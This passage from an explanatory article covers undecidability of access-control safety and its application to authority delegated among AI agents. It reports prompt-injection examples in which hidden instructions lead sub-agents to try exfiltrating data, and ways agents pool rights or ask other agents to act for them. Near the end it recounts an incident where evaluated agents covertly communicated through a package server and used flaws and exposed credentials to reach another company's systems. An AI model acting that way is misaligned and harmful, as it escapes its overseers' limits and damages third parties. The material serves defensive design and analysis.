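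Harrison and colleagues wanted a test like this for protection systems. They had only their result for mono-operational systems, which they had failed to extend, and they thought it would be very difficult to find a class as useful as the LR(k) grammars. The take-grant model and the typed models later provided fast tests for much richer rules, but a designer has to keep to those rules to use the tests.

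The 1976 paper concludes that the theorem should not "dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, since it only means that they must work on individual or restricted cases, as they had undoubtedly realised already. The proof shows that, for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm covers all the starting states. The paper states this result for "a given system", which does not mean every system, since other sets of commands, such as Sam's, do have an algorithm.

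The same inference has reappeared in work on AI agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict for every agent whether it will run a dangerous program, though they leave room for weaker notions of safety. *SoK* (2025) claims that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. That claim doesn't follow, because a theorem about all agents doesn't rule out proving a limit on what a particular agent can do.

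### "Owner-controlled access is undecidable"

In most operating systems, a file's owner decides who else may use it, which is called discretionary access control. In 2004, Solworth and Sloan asserted that safety is in general undecidable under discretionary access control, and proposed a new scheme to solve the problem. Li and Tripunitara called this belief a myth and suggested that it came from equating discretionary access control with the HRU model.

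The HRU model can describe systems in which owners control nothing, such as one whose only command runs without testing for any rights. Safety can therefore be undecidable for HRU systems as a whole and still be easy to decide for the owner-controlled ones among them. Conversely, some owner-controlled systems fit badly into the HRU model. For example, when an administrator removes a user, somebody else may have to take over all the user's files in the same step. A single HRU command cannot do this because it cannot loop over a list of unknown length.

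Li and Tripunitara then gave an algorithm for the Graham–Denning scheme, which they believed to be the first published scheme for discretionary access control. Its main rules are:

- The owner of an object can give any subject an ordinary right over it, such as read, with or without a copy flag.
- A subject that holds a right with the copy flag can pass it on, with or without the flag.
- Subjects can own other subjects. Every subject has exactly one owner, except a "universal" subject at the top, and ownership never runs in a circle.
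- The owner of a subject can destroy it, and then takes over everything it owned.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Joe could ever get write over Data if certain trusted subjects make no changes. After excluding rights that the system doesn't have, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. If Joe already has the right, answer "unsafe".
2. If every subject is trusted, answer "safe", because nobody will change anything.
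3. If Data does not exist yet, answer "unsafe", because an untrusted subject could create it and give Joe the right.
4. If an untrusted subject has write over Data with the copy flag, answer "unsafe".
5. From each owner of Data, follow the chain of ownership upwards, from the owner to the owner's owner and so on. If an untrusted subject is in the chain, answer "unsafe".
6. Otherwise, answer "safe".

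Suppose Sam owns Data, Ann owns Sam, and the universal subject owns both Ann and Joe. Nobody has a right with the copy flag. If Joe is the only untrusted subject, the answer is "safe", however many subjects and files he creates. Everything he creates is below him in the ownership tree, so it can never enter the chain of owners above Data.

If Ann is also untrusted, the answer is "unsafe", even though Sam is trustworthy and Ann has no right over Data, because she can destroy Sam, become the owner of Data and give Joe the right to write to it. The published algorithm does not check the universal subject in step 5, so the analyst has to assume that nobody untrusted can act as that subject.

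The running time is at most proportional to the cube of the size of the starting state and the set of rights. Li and Tripunitara considered the objection that safety in such schemes is trivial, since an untrusted owner can obviously give access to anybody. They replied that finding one or two conditions that make a system unsafe is easier than finding them all, and that their own proof was not trivial. A quick check of owners would miss a case like Ann's route to Data.

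The technical-report version of Li and Tripunitara's paper adds a result for the Griffiths–Wade scheme, the basis of access control in most relational databases of the time. This scheme is harder to analyse because a right over a view, which presents selected data from other tables, depends on rights over those tables. Safety is still decidable, in time proportional to the fourth power of the size of the starting state.

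These algorithms don't cover every system in which owners control access. If a designer added the commands of the Turing machine construction to the Graham–Denning scheme, owners would still control their files but safety would be undecidable. The general claim that safety is undecidable when owners control access is still false, and Solworth and Sloan proposed a replacement because of it. According to Li and Tripunitara, the replacement had no way to remove subjects or objects, and to reproduce a simple owner-controlled scheme it needed a separate data structure for each new object, with a size that grew exponentially with the number of rights.

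### "Real machines are finite"

Every real computer limits the number of subjects and objects, which makes safety decidable, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledged. That alone doesn't make the theorem irrelevant, because a search that is guaranteed to end may still take far too long to carry out.

With 50 users, 1,000 files and three rights, there are 150,000 facts about who may do what to which file. Each can be true or false, so there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The problem without creation is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no method that always avoids a very long search.

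The same argument would make the halting problem irrelevant. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle decide whether any given program on it will stop, but the number of states is too large for this to help programmers. A limit on the number of files also depends on the hardware, so a proof of safety that relies on the size of the disk no longer holds once somebody installs a larger one.

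PSPACE-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, so it doesn't show that a given system is hard to analyse. Reachability in role policies is also PSPACE-complete, yet some large policies were quick to analyse after pruning.

In practice, an analyst needs to know how many new subjects and objects to consider. The proofs for mono-operational systems and for acyclic attenuating schemes each give a limit, but no general formula gives one for every HRU system. An analyst who assumes a limit therefore needs to justify it from the system's own rules.

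### "Capability systems are decidable and access control lists are not"

Safety is decidable in linear time in the take-grant model, where subjects hold rights and pass them on much as programs do with capabilities. Safety is undecidable in the HRU model, which uses an access matrix. Readers who associate the matrix with access control lists may conclude that the difference is due to capabilities.

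The access matrix describes both access control lists and capability lists. Harrison and colleagues noted this in 1976, and the point still appears in Stanford course slides from 2026. An HRU command tests and changes the same cells however the system stores them, so the Turing machine construction works just as well with capability lists. Conversely, safety in the Graham–Denning scheme is decidable even if each object has an access control list that its owner edits.

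The difference lies in the rules for changing the matrix. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, made this point in defence of capabilities. They were arguing against the common belief that lists and capabilities are equivalent because both record the same facts. A matrix shows who has access at one moment, they replied, and no description of a security mechanism is complete without the rules by which access can change. They compared four models that people often confuse:

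| Model | Who can usually change access | Must a subject have access to the recipient before passing on a right? |
|---|---|---|
| access control lists | whoever may edit the resource's list | not specified |
| capabilities as rows of the matrix | each subject, for its own rights | not specified |
| capabilities as keys | each subject, for its own rights | no |
| object capabilities | each subject, for its own rights | yes |

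In the third model, a capability is like a key that its holder can copy for anybody. Miller and colleagues give signed certificates as a real example, since the holder can send a copy to anyone.

Object capabilities are references from one program component to another, and a component can send messages only to components it has references to. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs references to both of them. If she has no reference to Eve, she must get one before she can give Eve anything. With ordinary access control lists, by contrast, Alice can add Eve to the list for any file she owns if she knows Eve's name.

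Under this rule, if no path of references connects two groups of components, no component has access to both groups, so none can ever introduce a member of one to a member of the other. Creating new components doesn't help, for the same reason as in the take-grant model. Miller and Shapiro summarize this in *Paradigm Regained* as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An analyst can therefore check in linear time that no path connects an untrusted program to a resource, which shows that the program will never gain access to it. Advocates of capabilities are right to count this as an advantage.

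The rule doesn't make every safety question decidable, though. Even the Turing machine construction follows it, in that none of its commands connects two existing subjects. Each new subject gets a link only to its creator, so the whole tape is one connected group, and the undecidable question is whether the right qf will ever appear inside that group. Checking for a path can rule out access between separate groups, but it can't determine whether a right will spread within a connected one.

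Miller and Shapiro say the 1976 theorem shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules with an undecidable safety question. They say people often misread it as meaning that nobody can ever calculate a limit on how permissions will spread. They cite three protection systems whose safety is decidable, including the take-grant model.

### "Undecidable means unusable"

An analysis can be useful without giving an exact answer in every case. If the states that a system can reach are hard to describe, an analyst can look for an over-approximation, which is a larger set of states that includes all of them and is easier to describe. If the unwanted right appears nowhere in the larger set, no reachable state contains it, so the system is safe. If the right does appear, it may be only in states that the system can never reach, which would make the result a false alarm.

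An analyst can prove that the larger set includes every reachable state without listing those states, by checking that the starting state is in the set and that no command leads from a state inside it to one outside. Every sequence of commands, however long, then stays inside the set. To show that Joe can never own Data, for example, the analyst can use the set of all states in which Data exists and Joe does not own it. None of the seven commands in Sam's system leads out of that set.

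A very crude over-approximation works for every HRU system. It ignores who holds each right and keeps one list of the rights that might exist somewhere in the matrix:

1. List all the rights in the starting matrix.
2. Find a command whose tests mention only rights on the list, and add every right that the command enters.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing.

The list can grow at most once for each right in the system, so the method always finishes. A right that is not on the final list can never enter the matrix. In the small system where alice owns a file but an owner can grant read only if they already hold it, the list starts with own. The one command that enters read tests for both own and read, so read never joins the list, and the method correctly shows that nobody can ever obtain it.

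The same method can also raise a false alarm. Consider a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape with these two rules:

- δ(q0, blank) = (q1, 1, R): from q0 on a blank, write 1, move right and enter q1.
- δ(q1, 1) = (qf, 1, L): from q1 on a 1, write 1, move left and enter qf.

After one step, the head is on a blank cell in state q1. No rule applies, so the machine never reaches qf, and the corresponding protection system is safe for that right. But the list starts with q0, blank and end, and the EXTEND command for the first rule adds q1, 1 and own. The LEFT command for the second rule tests for own, q1 and 1, which are now all on the list, so the method adds qf and reports a possible leak. This happens because the list does not record that the 1 and the head are in different cells.

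A more detailed analysis would track the cells and avoid this mistake, but no refinement can remove all false alarms, because that would give an algorithm that decides safety for every system.

Miller and Shapiro point out that knowing how some programs behave makes an over-approximation tighter, as it did for the caretaker. They argue that researchers who considered only the arrangement of permissions, and so in effect treated every program as hostile, wrongly claimed to have proved that capability systems cannot revoke access or confine an untrusted program. Those researchers mistakenly treated a finding that access might spread as proof that it would.

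A "safe" result is reliable only if the over-approximation includes every step the system allows. Leaving out deletions, for example, is acceptable for HRU commands under simple-safety but not for role policies with negative preconditions.

Someone analysing an existing system has to investigate each alarm, but a designer can instead change the rules until the check succeeds, as a language designer rewrites a grammar that fails the LR(k) test. The designer might forbid cycles of creation, or remove the only link between two groups of subjects. Such changes sometimes exclude a harmless policy, and whether that matters depends on what the users need.

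Despite the theorem, a system can also still block a leak at the moment it would happen. If Joe must never write to Data, the system can refuse any operation that would enter write into Joe's cell for Data in the access matrix, and this requires no prediction. But the refusal protects only the cells that somebody has listed, and it may block Joe when he has a good reason to need access. If Sam wants to know how far a right could spread before he shares that right, he still needs rules simple enough to analyse.

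## How far authority delegated to AI agents can spread

Sam's question about sharing also arises when a person gives rights to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent may read files, run programs and start sub-agents, passing them some of its work and rights. Users, agents and any tools with their own permissions are subjects in a protection system, and the delegation rules are its commands.

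The answer depends on those rules, as a small example shows. Ann and Joe work for a company where a program called Script prepares sales statistics. Script runs under its own account, which can also read the payroll file:

| | Sales | Script | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | read, delete | edit | – |
| **Joe** | – | run | – |
| **Script** | read | – | read |

Ann gives her agent, Planner, read over Sales and edit over Script. Planner starts a sub-agent, Helper, and gives it edit over Script. Joe uses Helper too, and gives it run over Script:

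```
Ann --read Sales, edit Script--> Planner --edit Script--> Helper <--run Script-- Joe
```

Ann and Joe make no further grants, and Script is an ordinary program that gives no rights away. Could any agent ever delete Sales or read Payroll?

### Delegation that only narrows

Suppose that agents can start sub-agents freely but can give away only rights they hold:

```
command DELEGATE_edit(giver, receiver, file)
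    if    edit in (giver, file)
    then  enter edit into (receiver, file)
end
```

The delegation command tests one condition and creation tests none, so Harrison and Ruzzo's result for mono-conditional systems shows that safety is decidable here. Every delegation copies a right that some agent already has, so no agent can gain a right over an existing file unless a person gave that right to an agent. Ann kept delete to herself and nobody gave any agent access to Payroll, so no agent can gain either, however many sub-agents there are.

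Several recent designs enforce this kind of attenuation. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes grants that list a purpose, the kinds of data covered, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further delegations may follow. A sub-agent's grant may narrow these but never widen them, and it must allow fewer further delegations than the grant it came from. In one example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and starts a sub-agent to format the text. A clause hidden in the contract instructs the sub-agent to send the text to an outside web address. The system blocks this because the sub-agent's grant allows it to send text only to the user.

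*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority as the intersection of the rights along its delegation chain, so no chain can exceed the grant at its root. But Helper is at the end of two chains. Ann's chain gives it edit over Script and Joe's gives it run, so it holds a combination that neither Ann nor Joe granted. Helper can also pass run to Planner. An agent can therefore hold at most the union of all the root grants, which in this example is read over Sales, plus edit and run over Script.

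Tran-Truong and colleagues' design prevents some pooling, because a single grant must cover the data, the operation and the destination. If Ann's grant covers sales data but only internal destinations, and Joe's covers the public website but only public data, Helper cannot publish sales figures by reading them under one grant and sending them under the other. This works only if the labels on the data are correct. The design also doesn't stop Helper from editing under one grant and running under another, since each is a complete action with its own grant.

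Deployed agents do not always narrow, or attenuate, the authority they delegate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that chains of agents often lack explicit attenuation, so a sub-agent asked only to summarise a document may inherit the right to change it. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska tested a prototype for healthcare reimbursements against 15 kinds of attack. It rejected 14, and the remaining test showed that the prototype did not check whether delegated authority had been narrowed.

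*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, the participants in three coding agents could bring about. In every configuration of Codex and OpenCode, sub-agents had as much authority as the main agent. In Gemini CLI, one type of sub-agent had the same authority as its parent in most configurations, and another type had far less. Giving a sub-agent all of its parent's rights doesn't enlarge the combined set of rights the agents hold, so a safety test gives the same answer, but an attacker then has more agents through which to use those rights.

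### Tools that combine rights

The example has so far ignored what Script does. Anyone who can both edit and run it can make it print the payroll file, because it runs under an account that can read that file. Suppose the payroll file also contains the password to the company's bank account. This adds two rules:

- edit over Script and run over Script together give read over Payroll.
- read over Payroll gives use over Bank.

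*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general method for such rules. It computes the closure of a set of rights, meaning everything that someone who starts with them could acquire. Like the crude over-approximation for HRU systems, it adds rights to a list until the rules produce no new ones. Each rule has a counter that starts at the number of rights the rule requires and drops by one as the method processes each of them. When the counter reaches zero, the method adds the rule's result to the list. The counters keep the running time linear in the size of the rules.

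For Helper, the counters change as follows:

| Right taken from the list | Payroll rule | Bank rule | Right added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 2 | 1 | – |
| edit over Script | 1 | 1 | – |
| run over Script | 0 | 1 | read over Payroll |
| read over Payroll | 0 | 0 | use over Bank |

Neither the rights Ann delegated nor the right Joe delegated leads to anything new alone, but together they open the bank account. An auditor who checked the two grants separately would approve both. Spera proves that this can happen whenever a rule requires two abilities at once, and that it cannot happen if every rule requires only one. Agents can now acquire at most the closure of the union of the root grants.

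To check groups of agents quickly, Spera proposes listing all minimal unsafe combinations in advance, meaning those that become safe if they lose any one member. An algorithm can recognise such a combination in polynomial time by computing the closure of the whole combination and then the closure with each member left out, so Spera's claim that the problem is coNP-complete is false unless P equals NP. The length of the list can still be a problem. If an attack has 20 requirements and either of two rights meets each of them, there are more than a million minimal combinations. An analyst with only one group of agents to check can skip the list and compute the closure of their pooled rights.

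Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools contained steps that depend on two or more abilities. Such dependencies are common, but the abilities include functions such as flight search as well as permissions, so the figure doesn't measure how often the dependencies lead to forbidden access.

A system can also block dangerous combinations of actions while agents are working. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records each session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an outside email. In tests that inserted attacks into agents' work, the rate of successful data theft on one benchmark fell from 75–100% to zero. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

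This protection covers only the combinations somebody has listed, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot act across sessions. If Helper edits Script in a session for Ann and runs it in a session for Joe, neither session contains the forbidden pair.

### Resources that bring new rights

The closure can miss rights if its list of rules is incomplete, and sometimes nobody knows in advance what a tool will return. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The order, payment and delivery all pass their checks, but the provider's settings attach an administrator's credential to the computer, so the agent gains rights that nobody meant to give it.

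In their design, a purchase or other request does not by itself give an agent usable rights:

1. A trusted program, the broker, holds whatever the provider returns where the agent cannot use it.
2. The broker finds out from the provider's records what the new resource can actually do.
3. It checks the resource together with everything the task already holds.
4. If the whole collection is within the limits, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker.

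Checking everything an agent holds makes it possible to limit combinations. For example, a rule could let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. A spending limit could not express this rule, nor could it stop an agent from using four accounts to get four free workers when the task allows only one.

The design accepted all 20 harmless sequences in Zhu and Wang's main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang defined these cases themselves, so the result mainly shows that the design does what they specified. Obtaining the information that the check requires may be harder, since none of the 32 items they examined from five outside sources supplied all of it. They cover only resource types that are registered in advance and have decidable rules, because the general problem is undecidable.

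### Agents that write permission rules

Suppose agents can also add permission rules. As with cloud policies, the question about Payroll is easy to answer if Helper may write any rule, but restricting which rules it may write can make the question hard.

For example, agents might be able to add any rule that fits one of the company's templates. The templates let a rule check for three rights, start a new agent, link it to an existing one, and add and delete several rights in one step. If rules can check only that rights are present, not that they are absent, adding a rule never disables another. An analyst can therefore assume that agents have already added every rule the templates allow, which gives an HRU system with the templates as its commands.

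The templates could include the commands of the Turing machine construction, plus one that grants read access to Payroll to any agent that holds the qf right. Some agent can then read Payroll if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide for every set of templates whether an agent can read Payroll.

A designer can avoid undecidability by restricting what agents can create. In the system that *Right to History* (2026) describes, only people can create agents, and an agent can delegate only permissions it has. If nothing else can create subjects or objects, the system can reach only finitely many states before a person next acts, so a search can check them all. A milder restriction would give agents types and forbid cycles of creation among those types, as in the typed models.

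### Keeping publication away from agents

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, instead prevent agents from changing the rules at all. Their setting is international trade, where companies share documents such as certificates of origin through software that enforces published policies. Agents draft these policies, and people approve them. Lee and Lee prove that agents cannot change the published rules if four conditions hold:

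1. No action available to an agent publishes a policy.
2. Publishing requires an approval token from a trusted service.
3. No sequence of agent actions can produce such a token.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the provider has stored at that moment, whatever text an agent sends.

An agent can then hold only rights that the published rules already gave, so the safety question is decidable from the rules themselves. Lee and Lee call this result "shallow by design". The proof works because agents' actions leave the whole record of permissions unchanged. Fixing the commands would not have been enough, since the HRU theorem applies to fixed commands too.

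Agents can still influence what people publish. To measure the danger, Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a policy and evaluated each on 344,512 possible requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed who could do what or weakened a duty, such as the duty to anonymise names.

Six of the 75 edits changed no policy text and only moved a field, such as the name of a shipment's recipient, from the class of identities to a less sensitive class. Moving a field to the class of public facts allowed 80 requests that the system had refused. An automatic check that compared only the policy text missed all six. Of the 69 text edits that had an effect, it missed 33 when it applied its conditions literally. When it applied them more broadly, it missed none but also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

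Lee and Lee constructed the edits to show that harm is possible, so 75 out of 90 does not estimate how often real drafts would be harmful. They also did not test whether human reviewers would notice a bad edit. In their simulations, a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating companies, and an overworked reviewer may approve almost anything. The proof assumes that reviewers can be trusted, so it does not cover what they might approve by mistake. Smaller decisions need similar care. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) warns that a party trusted only to answer permission prompts may end up changing the policy.

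### Conditional rules that a program can analyse

People may still want rules that depend on an agent's past actions, such as a spending limit. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied whether a program can determine if any sequence of actions would violate a given policy. The problem is undecidable for policies with two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero, because two such counters can simulate a Turing machine.

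Ray also describes a useful class of policies for which an algorithm can answer the question using only polynomial memory. A policy in this class can remember names and compare them, and can count under these restrictions:

- Counters never go down.
- A test may compare one counter, or that counter plus the amount in the current action, with a fixed number. It may not compare two counters.
- If the policy keeps separate records for each recipient, an action can read and change only the record of the recipient it names.
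- Separate parts of the policy cannot test one another's records.

A limit of 100 dollars per recipient shows why this works. Once a recipient's total exceeds 100 dollars, the exact amount no longer matters, so if amounts are in whole dollars, there are only 102 cases: each total from 0 to 100, and anything over 100. Recipients do not affect one another, so the analysis needs to follow only one of them.

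The class includes rules that require a login before access, set quotas, or ban sending after a user revokes access. It excludes a spending limit that credits refunds, because the counter would have to go down. Ray's result concerns what agents do with the rights they have, not who can gain rights, but it gives designers a language for conditional rules that can still be analyzed.

### Unpredictable agents

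The HRU theorem is about permission rules, but another undecidability argument applies to the behaviour of agents. *SoK* describes an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and delete a system's root directory if the machine halts. No program can predict, for every such agent, whether it will try to delete the directory, since that would solve the halting problem. Franco and Gershenson add that limits on an agent's context and running time make its behaviour decidable in principle, but that predicting it is still PSPACE-complete, even with a full description of the agent.

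Safety analysis covers every sequence of steps that the rules allow, so it does not need such predictions. If the agent in the example cannot obtain the right to delete the root directory, and the system checks every action, the directory is safe whether or not the machine halts.

An experiment by Tran-Truong and colleagues illustrates the difference between what an agent tries to do and what it can do. They gave two language models tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44, but a monitor outside the models blocked every one of these actions.

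The drawback is that the analysis is pessimistic. If the agent has the right to delete the root directory, the analysis reports a danger even if the machine never halts. *SoK* gives the example of an agent that may read email and could use that right to summarise meetings or to collect password-reset links. The access matrix is the same in both cases, so the analysis must assume the worse one.

For an agent with broad rights, the worst case may include nearly every outcome. Chen and colleagues found that in the "Full Access" mode of Codex, the main agent could bring about all 599 outcomes on its own. In the modes that ask a reviewer for approval, the system could bring about 597, but the agent could bring about only 53% of those alone. If a safety analysis assumed that the reviewer would approve anything, there would be almost no difference between the modes in its results.

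Setting a tighter limit requires knowing how some subjects behave. An analyst can model ordinary tools, as Spiessens and Van Roy modelled the caretaker. Language models usually have to be checked one action at a time, and some of those judgments are wrong. In one of Ray's experiments, a small model checked each action before it happened. This cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the checker blocked 78% of all actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A larger model used as the checker blocked only 12% of actions, but 30 attacks succeeded.

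Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, recommend reporting separately whether an action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, and whether it is what the user wanted. The first question has a definite answer, but a system can only estimate the user's intent, because intent has no formal definition, and should report how uncertain that estimate is.

### Taking rights back

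Suppose Ann revokes Planner's right to edit Script. Helper should probably lose the same right if it came only from Planner, but should keep it if Ann also granted it directly. The access matrix before the revocation is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether Helper should keep the right.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, calculated how much data a system must store to track access rights. For 100 agents and one right, about 100 bits are enough if grants can't be revoked, since the system needs to record only who has the right. If grants can be revoked individually and the system keeps old grants on record, it needs about 10,000 bits, one for each possible grant from one party to another.

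The two main kinds of revocation are cascading and persistent. When someone loses a right, cascading revocation also deletes the grants they made. Persistent revocation keeps those grants dormant, and they take effect again if the person regains the right. Anyone analyzing a persistent system after a revocation therefore has to include the dormant grants in the starting state.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could work out the consequences of a revocation. Each test was a pair of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Given short extracts from the history, four models each answered at most 2 of 16 pairs correctly. When a trusted program supplied the right decision, they each answered 15 or 16 correctly. This suggests that systems should not rely on a model's memory of who granted what.

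A revocation may also come too late. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent's plan has changed, and that stored results can outlast the right to read their source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a revocation must interrupt tasks already in progress, because a check at the start of a task cannot detect later changes.

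In Lee and Lee's tests, checking every action added about 20 milliseconds to each use of a tool, or one second to a plan with 50 steps. The first refusal came 34 milliseconds after a revocation. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all the delay, but let 99 more actions through after the right was revoked.

Stopping a task halfway can also hurt the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the deposit. They propose that a grant include the steps for undoing an action as well as permission to take it.

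### What the permission record leaves out

An agent can sometimes get something done without holding the right to do it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that asks another, which has the necessary permission, to act for it. The request transfers no rights, so the access matrix does not change. Agents based on language models are especially likely to comply, because developers generally do not train them to question whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. An analyst can allow for such requests by assuming that whoever can send an agent instructions can make it do anything it has the right to do. If the other agent belongs to another company, the analyst has to include its rights in the union too.

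Acting for someone else is often legitimate. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the example of a payment service that moves money for a customer who has no direct access to the banking system. It suggests recording what each person is entitled to cause, as well as what they may do directly. The service may then act on a request only if the customer was entitled to cause the result.

Information can also reach an agent that has no right to read it, as the de facto rules of the take-grant model describe. Lee and Lee's system can refuse to show a sub-agent a confidential name, but a parent agent that knows the name can include it in the sub-agent's instructions. The system also removes protected fields from documents before a model sees them. This worked in all 105 ordinary test cases but failed in all seven scored cases where the protected value appeared outside those fields, such as in a free-text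 remark. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages cannot prevent leaks through a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see.

Some information, such as a password in a file, gives access rights to anyone who reads it, which is why the example needed a rule leading from Payroll to Bank. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, several parties shared a secret key for certifying how much authority a request carried. Anyone with the key could change the stated authority and produce a valid certificate for it. They could then use more authority than the official grants showed.

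Software flaws can also let agents go beyond the recorded rules. Lee and Lee describe a July 2026 incident involving agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a server that supplied software packages, and they used the server to communicate with one another. They then used previously unknown flaws and exposed credentials to reach another company's production systems. An analysis of information flow might have revealed the shared channel, but a model of the recorded permissions could not have included the unknown flaws.
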